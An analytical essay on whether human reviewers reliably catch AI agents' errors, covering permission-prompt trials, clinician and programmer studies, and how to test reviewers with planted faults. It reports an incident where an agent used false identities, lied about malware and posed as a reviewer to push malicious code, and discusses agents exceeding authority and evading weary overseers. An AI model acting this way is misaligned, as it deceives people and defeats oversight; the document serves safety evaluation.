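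Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. That trigger seems too weak, because an overseer who misses most errors can still clearly pass a checklist, as would have happened on Volvo's track. A better trigger would be how much harm the system could do if its overseer failed.

### Ben Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of officials, which is to judge an algorithm's advice and override it when it is wrong. In the research he reviewed, people often deferred to bad advice or overrode good advice, and sometimes added their own biases.

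He then argued that the policies do harm because they make flawed systems acceptable. An agency that could not justify letting an algorithm decide who receives a benefit may adopt the same algorithm once an official has to sign off on each decision. If the official cannot reliably catch its errors, the decisions are hardly better, but the agency and the vendor can blame the official when something goes wrong. The sign-off requirement therefore creates Elish's moral crumple zone before any failure occurs.

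Ben Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate at all and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

One reply is that review has purposes other than catching errors, since a named official with authority over a decision can be made to explain it and a program cannot. This supports keeping people involved only if they have real power over the outcome. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

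Contestability is a stronger reason for human review. EU data protection law gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions the right to have a person intervene and to challenge the result. Someone refused a loan because of another person's debt can say so and supply the documents. Because the applicant has already pointed out the error, the reviewer does not have to spot a rare mistake among many correct decisions, and the vigilance decrement and complacency have little effect. This does not protect people who never learn that a system made a mistake about them.

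Review can also help developers learn. If a fault recurs 1,000 times and reviewers catch only 5 percent of cases, they see it about 50 times, which is enough for engineers to find and fix the cause. But if a fault causes a catastrophe the first time it occurs, the same reviewers would very probably miss it. Review with a 5 percent catch rate can therefore be worth paying for, even though it deserves almost no credit in a safety case.

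The most direct reply to Ben Green is that oversight often fails because organizations design it badly. Gaube and colleagues recommend that organizations choose suitable overseers, give them enough time and information, and provide tools that flag likely errors. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, and accept that effective oversight may sometimes be impossible. Green also wants evidence that a particular arrangement works, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. It matters most where nobody has that evidence yet, because Green's proposal would bar an agency from using the system.

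## What happens when people supervise AI: trials and field data

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a trial of whether people notice a dangerous request from Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Until then, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. For the trial, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no harm.

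The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including nearly all of those the testers stopped. If the testers had matched the 90 percent success rate that chemical companies usually assume for an operator, about 105 of them would have approved the dangerous command, but 910 did.

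Testers stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Vigilance decrement and automation complacency would both produce such a fall. Differences between testers could also produce it, because people who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers worked on unfamiliar code in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at risk. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and real dangers are often less obvious than the planted command. Even if developers at work caught dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still miss about six in ten.

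Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, and a week later it began making auto mode the default on most plans. Auto mode is meant to block commands like those used in the trial, but it does less well on subtler cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude exceeded what an employee had authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent. The company said auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

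In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on the trial, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is safer than constantly asking people to click "OK". But Willison notes that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the commands, and wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that it resists malicious instructions hidden in web pages or files.

If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. That leaves the person with the difficult cases, as Bainbridge described.

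### Fewer prompts in plain language

A smaller experiment with no company sponsor found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of the 18 actions it proposed were necessary for its tasks. The other seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action stopped about 60 percent of the unnecessary ones.

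These prompts were easier to judge than Anthropic's because they described each action in plain language and included details such as the recipient or the amount of money. Participants also saw only 18 prompts, and more than a third of them called for a refusal, so they had little time to form a habit of approving. Some of the unnecessary actions were mild enough that participants may have been happy to accept them. Thirty of the 34 participants, for example, let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. With that action excluded, the catch rate was about 68 percent.

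Another 35 participants set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions. Overall, the share of unnecessary actions they stopped was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group that decided on each action individually. Both groups reported feeling highly in control, so users' sense of control is weak evidence that a permission system protects them.

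The catch rate was 14 percent in one trial and 60 percent in another, so an assessor cannot apply one product's figure to another. The rate depends on what the prompt shows, how many prompts came before it and how often the right answer is no.

### Checking finished work

People who review an agent's finished work can examine it more closely than they could a single command, but they may still check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect that the supplied tests did not catch. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functionality.

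The programmers fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 percent. The researchers followed how far each review got:

| Stage of the review | Tasks that reached it, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Programmer did some checking beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checking addressed a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Checking produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Programmer recognized the defect | 30 |
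| Programmer fixed it | 26 |

Programmers fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not.

The biggest drop was from the number of reviewers who ran any extra checks to the number who ran a relevant one. A company that recorded only whether its reviewers had run extra checks would have counted 65 of the 71 reviews as satisfactory. Tesla's steering-wheel sensor had a similar weakness. The programmers' confidence was no better a guide. They rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 percent of the tasks where they missed the defect.

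The programmers' results improved from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three, after the researchers showed them how they had done. Practice may explain part of this, and so may learning that the agent could be wrong even when every test passed. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects right after a task in which the tests visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence that a visible failure makes people careful for just a short time.

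Programmers fixed 75 percent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest, so a different set of tasks could have produced a very different average.

### Microsoft's clearer display and unwarranted confidence

Better displays are an obvious remedy, and Microsoft Research has tested several. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies in which employees of a large technology company, 12 in each study, checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser.

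The first study used the agent's existing display, a long log of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

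In the second study, the researchers summarized an agent's finished tasks in different formats and asked participants whether its answers were correct. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each format was used with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that process but can hide a mistake within a single step.

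The third study tested a new interface built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each item linked to the relevant part of the log, and a green check mark, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met the requirement. Participants judged eight answers each, half with the new interface and half with the old:

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 72.9 percent | 77.1 percent |
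| Average time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the gain came entirely from right answers, two of which participants had rejected with the old interface. The new interface made people faster and more confident but did not help them catch more errors.

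The researchers suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. The marks were based on the agent's own log, so a requirement wrongly logged as complete still got a green check. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants could also do the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Still, a company choosing a display based on speed and user confidence would have picked the new one and might have assumed that it helped users catch more errors.

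### Clinicians given wrong advice

Expertise offers only limited protection against automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

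When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 percent to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 percent among very experienced ones. The experiment used invented advice that was wrong 30 percent of the time, and few hospitals would keep a product with that error rate. If errors were rarer, radiologists might catch an even smaller share of them, since they would have more reason to trust the system.

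Trials with large language models have found smaller but substantial effects. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half were offered ChatGPT's normal advice, and the other half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three cases. About 70 percent of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

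Physicians who received the normal advice chose the right diagnosis in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for those whose advice included planted errors. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so that average understates how much the errors reduced accuracy. If those physicians did as well as the first group on the unaltered cases, they got only about 62 percent of the altered ones right.

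Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, show that AI advice can improve physicians' overall accuracy even when they often fail to catch its mistakes. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

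In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, so some wrong answers may have been more convincing for other reasons. But the pattern suggests that citations, which companies often add so that people can check an answer, can also make people accept a wrong one. Even if a hospital has good reason to use such a system, it could be wrong to claim that its physicians will catch the system's errors.

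Some experts do resist bad advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with AI help. The AI was wrong in 120 of these, and the pathologists were led into error by adopting its prediction in 12. That is 0.2 percent of all assessments, but the relevant rate is about one in ten, because they could only be misled when the AI was wrong. This is much better than the radiologists' result, perhaps because the pathologists could see clear evidence against the AI's prediction in the tissue.

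### What users approve in practice

Experiments use unusual conditions, so data on what people do at work are a useful comparison. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

The 97 percent approval rate does not by itself show that users are careless. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe. But the high rejection rate for plans suggests that many users read them. Plans describe the work in ordinary language and appear when the user is already thinking about the task.

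The trial offers a rough way to interpret the approval rate. Users refuse about 3 percent of all prompts, while testers refused 17 percent of dangerous ones early in a session, so at least some testers were distinguishing dangerous prompts from ordinary ones. After 50 prompts, testers refused only 5 percent of dangerous prompts, barely above the users' rate for all prompts. The testers and users were different people, but an assessor should still hesitate to give any credit for an approval that late in a session.

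Many users have also reduced the approval prompts they see. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed any Python program, which lets an agent do nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so a safety argument based on users approving each action does not apply to those sessions.

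*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the action was approved automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt gave the user too little information; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the user cannot tell from it what the file will do. Like accident reports, this collection omits the occasions when users stopped the damage.

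*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because people may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. After one practitioner refused several requests, the agent tried another route. Refusing a prompt stops only that command, so the person may have to recognize the same danger again in a different form.

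### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that occurred under manual approval and under auto mode. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, taken only from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode, Claude Code took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

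Users chose the mode themselves rather than being randomly assigned, so those who chose auto mode may have had different skills or given the agent different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose, hypothetically, that people run 100,000 sessions in each mode and the software flags 1,000 of the manual ones and 3,000 of the automatic ones. At Anthropic's rates, 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones would be seriously harmful. Auto mode would then have a much lower rate of serious harm among flagged sessions but a slightly higher rate overall.

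The result is consistent with the trial and concerns work with real consequences. To measure the effect of the approval method, Anthropic would need to randomly assign users to a mode and count all their harmful sessions, including those its software did not flag.

### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the result afterward. To keep up with the volume of code, they used four shortcuts:

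- They took the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

The experiments show how the first two shortcuts can fail. Participants in Microsoft's experiment accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and the code in the Python tasks passed every supplied test despite its silent defects. The fourth shortcut removes the check where the reviewer is least able to replace it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after deciding that every line "looked legit".

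These shortcuts may be reasonable, because developers adjusted their effort to the stakes. A developer who read every line of code for a large shared system might sensibly skim a prototype.

Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and people's accounts of their own habits may differ from what they do. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Anthropic now promotes auto mode partly because it lets agents work for hours without interruption, which leaves more to check at the end.

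### The maintainer who refused

People sometimes stop a persistent AI agent. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could solve a hacking exercise. It had given the models internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

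In the most serious case, the agent proposed malicious code for an open-source project and tried to get it approved. It researched the project's maintainers, the volunteers who decide which changes to accept, and contacted them under false identities. According to *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), someone warned publicly that the proposal contained malware. The agent denied it, then used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. A maintainer refused to approve the code.

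The maintainer had advantages that users answering permission prompts often lack. The code came from a stranger, and the maintainer was responsible for the project and had no deadline for deciding. A member of the public had also become suspicious enough to run the code in an isolated environment. The isolation mattered because the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but warned that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". One refusal doesn't show how often maintainers would reject malicious proposals, and an agent can keep trying. If maintainers rejected 95 percent of them, an agent that approached 20 projects would still have about a 64 percent chance of getting at least one accepted, assuming independent decisions.

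AISI's staff did not notice the behavior until 28 July, three days after it began, when general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. They shut down all the runs within an hour. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and said it had not revisited that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It is now restricting what its test agents can reach online and adding monitoring that can block their actions as they happen.

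## Testing a human safeguard before a safety case relies on it

Reviewers' catch rates vary widely between tasks, so a company that wants to count its own reviewers as a safeguard has to measure their catch rates on the task they will be reviewing. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of 86 deployed agent systems found that 74 percent relied mainly on human evaluation.

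The most direct way to measure a human safeguard is a seeded-fault trial, in which a tester plants known failures in the material a reviewer checks and counts how many the reviewer stops. The company first has to decide exactly what it is claiming about the safeguard.

### From "a human reviews it" to a testable claim

Take a hypothetical company whose AI agent maintains the servers behind a payment service. The agent proposes about 40 changes per working day, or 10,000 a year, and an on-call engineer approves or rejects each one before it runs. If the safety case says only that "a human reviews every change", no result can refute it as long as somebody clicks a button. A testable version needs more detail:

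| Part of the claim | Payment service |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | any engineer on the on-call rota, including the least experienced |
| Failure | a change that stops live services, grants more access than the task needs, or sends data outside the company |
| Cues | the exact commands, and a list of the machines and accounts they affect |
| Workload | 40 changes in an eight-hour shift, alongside other duties |
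| Time limit | 15 minutes from proposal to decision |
| Correct action | reject the change and suspend the agent's access |
| Required catch rate | at least 90 percent |
| False alarms | at most 5 percent of harmless changes rejected |

The three kinds of failure resemble actions that auto mode blocked inside Anthropic. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session it tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods, which are small units of running software. When an employee asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

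The required catch rate depends on how often the agent fails and how much harm the company will accept. If one change in 1,000 is dangerous, the agent proposes ten dangerous changes a year. Engineers must stop nine in ten of these if the company tolerates one harmful change a year, and 99 in 100 if it tolerates only one a decade. The limit on false alarms is necessary because an engineer who rejected every change would have a perfect catch rate but make the agent useless.

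Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting an AI system's errors from taking over when it fails. The claim in the table covers only detection. If the company also expects engineers to run the payment service by hand after suspending the agent, that is a separate claim and needs its own test.

### Designing the trial

The company should pick reviewers for the test at random from the people who will do the job. In the Python experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. These figures are rough because the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But a company that tested its best engineers could easily report a higher catch rate than its night shift achieves. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so it is a poor reason for choosing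 a reviewer.

Engineers should agree in advance that the company may plant faults during the year, but they should not be told when or what kind. The trial should also not change what the company normally tells them about the agent's reliability. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an AI model checked another model's briefs against company filings. When told that the error rate was a tenth of its true value, the checking model verified seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true error rate. The experiment had no human reviewers, but people who believe an agent is nearly perfect have the same reason to check less.

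The trial should run for whole shifts and include some faults late in the day, after a long run of harmless changes, because catch rates fell over the session in Anthropic's trial. Some faults should also come with the other alarms that the same failure would trigger, which Boeing left out of its MCAS tests. A dangerous change may well appear while a server alarm is sounding and a colleague is waiting for an answer.

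The workload may rule out the claim before the trial starts. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went into repairs, but at 10.8 minutes each, 40 changes would take more than seven hours of an eight-hour shift.

The planted faults should vary in difficulty, and some should be omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were made by deleting something from a paper. Human reviewers may have the same weakness, since a missing step leaves nothing odd on the screen. The payment company could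 plant a deletion that lacks the usual backup.

The people who write the faults should keep some of them from the people who train the engineers or design the approval screen. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode, for example, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared one set of attacks and kept another secret. On the secret set, the improved version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed. Without that set, Anthropic could not have told whether auto mode had improved in general or only against the attacks Apollo had shared.

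A planted change must never run. The simplest way to ensure this is to alter only what the engineer sees, as Anthropic did. Someone should also be ready to call off the response if the engineer raises an emergency.

### Why rare faults are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. A reviewer who catches most faults in a test full of them may therefore miss a much larger share at work, where faults are rare.

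In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured how the rarity of cancer affects how often radiologists miss it in a working hospital. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a breast-screening service, which raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to only 1 percent. The 14 radiologists had consented to a study, but none reported recognizing a planted case. They missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a single session of about three hours. Half the cases in that session had cancer, and the radiologists missed 12 percent of the cancers. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed.

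The sessions also differed because one was real work and the other was obviously an experiment. Lack of motivation is unlikely to explain the lower catch rate in real work, since the radiologists had more reason to take care with what they thought were real patients. A hospital that relied on the laboratory session would have claimed a catch rate of 88 percent when its radiologists were achieving 70 percent.

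*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but they did not become reliably better or worse at telling targets from other items. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. Effects were larger in smaller studies, so the published average may be too high. Few studies tested target rates below 1 percent, whereas only 0.1 percent of the payment agent's changes are dangerous. An engineer reviewing those changes may well see an odd command and decide that it is probably fine.

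Planting faults frequently inflates the measured detection rate because it makes faults seem common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for either of two letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, the researchers added displays that always contained a target, which was the same letter 80 percent of the time. In the ordinary displays, students' detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be chance. If the payment company planted a mass deletion in every tenth change, its engineers would start looking for mass deletions. The trial would then overstate how many they catch in ordinary work, and it would be a poor measure of how well they catch changes that grant too much access.

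Feedback also affects the result. Becker and colleagues recommend telling people about planted targets they missed, while Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in experiments with feedback after every case. These findings are compatible because feedback on every case mostly confirms that nothing was there, while feedback only on planted targets suggests that targets are common. During a measurement, the company should tell engineers when they catch a planted fault, but wait until the end to tell them which ones they missed.

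A company could instead keep planting faults indefinitely so that its reviewers stay alert. Many countries require this at airports, where software projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that had not. The higher catch rate is then real, but the safety case can claim it only while the planting continues, and mainly for faults like the planted ones.

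Permanently inserting test cases also has drawbacks. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied 290 people who looked for cancerous blood cells on a labeling platform. When cancerous cells made up half of the feedback images instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve detection beyond what double screening achieved.

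### How many faults to plant

If reviewers catch each fault with probability *p*, they catch *k* faults in a row with probability *pᵏ*. Reviewers with a true catch rate of 86 percent would catch 20 out of 20 about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰), so a perfect score in 20 trials supports only a claim that the catch rate is at least about 86 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In general, *k* catches without a miss support a claimed rate of at least 0.05^(1/*k*) at the same confidence. Manufacturers use this formula to decide how many samples to test. Jose (2023) gives 59 samples for a 95 percent claim, and Process Excellence Network gives 299 for a 99 percent claim.

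| Claimed catch rate | Planted faults needed with no miss | Planted faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 29 | 46 |
| 95 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 99 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9 percent | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |

The shortest trial is often a bad choice because good reviewers can easily fail it. Engineers who catch 97 percent of faults on average would catch 29 out of 29 only 41 percent of the time. A trial with 61 faults and two misses allowed still supports a 90 percent claim, and the same engineers would pass it 72 percent of the time. The payment company chooses the longer trial and sets the pass mark before it starts, as the NRC requires for control-room trials.

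Planting 61 faults a year would raise the share of dangerous changes from 0.1 to about 0.7 percent, which is close to what Evans and colleagues did. The trial would take a year, and testing a 99 percent claim at the same pace would take nearly five years. Until the trial is complete, the safety case should give the engineers no credit, and the company should limit the agent to changes it can easily reverse.

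These sample sizes assume that the results are independent, but one careless engineer may miss many faults. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of faults per person and *r* measures how similar one person's results are. If ten engineers review 30 faults each and *r* is 0.1, the 300 faults count as only about 77 independent trials. Catching all 300 would then support a claimed detection rate of about 96 percent instead of 99. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a planted-defect result in AI code review that disappeared after this kind of correction. The original analysis had treated 24 results as independent.

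The 61 faults also support only a claim about the average across the mix tested. To claim 90 percent for each of the three kinds of failure separately, the company would need to test at least 29 faults of each kind, or 87 in all, with no misses.

### Two safeguards with the same blind spots

The payment company may also have software that checks each change, and it may be tempted to multiply the two miss rates together. The counts from Anthropic's trial show why this is a mistake:

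| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers missed 86.4 percent of the commands and auto mode missed 11.0 percent. If the misses were independent, the two together would miss 9.5 percent (0.864 × 0.110) and catch 90.5 percent. They actually caught 943 of 1,053, or 89.6 percent.

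A safety case depends on how much the person adds to the automated check. Testers caught 13.6 percent of all commands but only 6 of the 116 that auto mode let through, about 5 percent. If their catches had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The gap looks small because the testers caught so few commands overall. Allowing for chance in a sample of 116, the true rate is probably between 2 and 11 percent, still below 13.6 percent. The most likely reason is that some commands look harmless to both people and software.

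*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* argues that when AI acts as an adviser or auditor, its errors remain largely uncorrelated with lapses in human attention. This is plausible for lapses caused by tiredness, which have nothing to do with how the software works, but less plausible for faults that are hard to recognize, and Anthropic's counts suggest that such faults matter. The testers decided without seeing auto mode's verdict. Engineers who know that software has already approved a change may check it less carefully, which would increase the overlap between human and software errors.

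Assuming that reviewers' errors are independent is more dangerous when the reviewers are better. If the company's engineers and its software each catch 90 percent of dangerous changes, multiplying their miss rates gives a combined catch rate of 99 percent. If the engineers catch only half of what the software misses, the combined rate is 95 percent, and five times as many dangerous changes get through as the safety case predicts.

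The remedy is to test the engineers on faults that the software has let through. This takes more preparation. If the software blocks 89 percent of candidate faults, the company has to write about 550 to get 61 that pass.

Adding a second engineer raises the same problem. Epping and colleagues analyzed an experiment in which students classified blood cells, only 10 percent of them cancerous. The average student missed 51 percent of the cancerous cells, and the majority vote of seven students missed even more. Letting either engineer block a change avoids this, because a second opinion can then only add to the number of bad changes caught, provided the first engineer doesn't relax. But because bad changes are rare, both engineers are reluctant to object to the same doubtful ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an experiment in which searching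 in pairs did not improve detection of rare targets, though Becker and colleagues note that other research found a benefit.

### An agent that persuades or conceals

A planted fault is fixed text, so the engineer faces no opposition. A real agent explains its changes and may try again after a refusal. It may also lie, as one did in AISI's hacking exercise. An agent trying to get a harmful change past the payment company's engineers could split it into ten harmless-looking parts or wait until the end of a busy shift. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that an agent compromised by attackers could try to evade its overseers.

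The statistics no longer apply in that situation. A catch rate from planted faults predicts performance on real faults only if the two sets are similar and contain each kind of fault in similar proportions. Accidental errors may roughly meet this condition. But an agent trying to get a fault past the engineers will choose the kind they are worst at catching, so the relevant figure is their catch rate for the hardest faults the agent can construct. Engineers who catch 99 percent of a varied set may catch none of these. Mitchell and colleagues add that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures in advance, because developers build agents to work flexibly in many settings.

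The company can make the trial harder by having a skilled person or another AI model try to get bad changes approved, writing the explanations and choosing the timing. If the engineers approve those changes, their approval does not protect against deliberate deception. Catching the changes shows only that the engineers can resist this attacker, and the next version of the agent may be more persuasive. A poor result with ordinary planted faults also counts against the safeguard, because engineers who miss an undisguised mass deletion are unlikely to catch a disguised one.

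The safety case should therefore claim the measured catch rate only for accidental errors. For deliberate errors, it needs to rely on limits on what the agent can do even when the engineer has been fooled.

### When the claim fails

If the payment company's engineers catch 45 of the 61 planted faults, or 74 percent, the company can claim with 95 percent confidence that they catch at least about 63 percent of such faults. It can use this lower figure in its safety case, but its estimate of harmful changes then rises from one a year to almost four, and it has to change something if it cannot accept that many.

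Limiting the agent's authority reduces the damage from a missed fault, though reviewers will still miss the same share of faults. An agent that can restart only 20 pods at a time cannot bring down 2,000 with one approved command.

Halving the number of changes each engineer reviews would double the time available for each change, but this helps only if engineers use the extra time to check the right things. A delay after approval can be more useful. If deleted data remain recoverable for a day, other staff may notice that something is missing.

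Changing the reviewers' task may help too. Epping and colleagues had some participants estimate how likely each cell was to be cancerous, then corrected the estimates using images with known answers. The combined judgments of nine people missed about 9 percent of the cancerous cells, compared with 28 percent for simple yes-or-no votes. Blood cells are much more uniform than server changes, so the company would have to test whether this works for its engineers. Any retest needs new faults, since the engineers will remember the old ones.

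The best protection against the most serious failures is an automatic barrier that does not depend on human approval. Anthropic designed auto mode never to approve sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. That rule still relies on software recognizing the action. A stronger barrier is to give the agent an account that cannot grant administrative access or reach the public internet, so neither the agent nor a tired engineer can make the mistake. The company has to test these barriers too, but it can repeat an automated test thousands of times.

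### When to test again

A trial measures one group of people supervising one version of a system, so its result can go out of date. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety case state how long it remains valid and what observations would invalidate it. For the payment service, any of these should prompt a retest:

- The company installs a new model or gives the agent new permissions.
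- It changes the approval screen or the automated check.
- Engineers handle more changes per shift than they did in the trial.
- New staff join the rota, or training changes substantially.
- Engineers start approving much faster or almost never reject anything.
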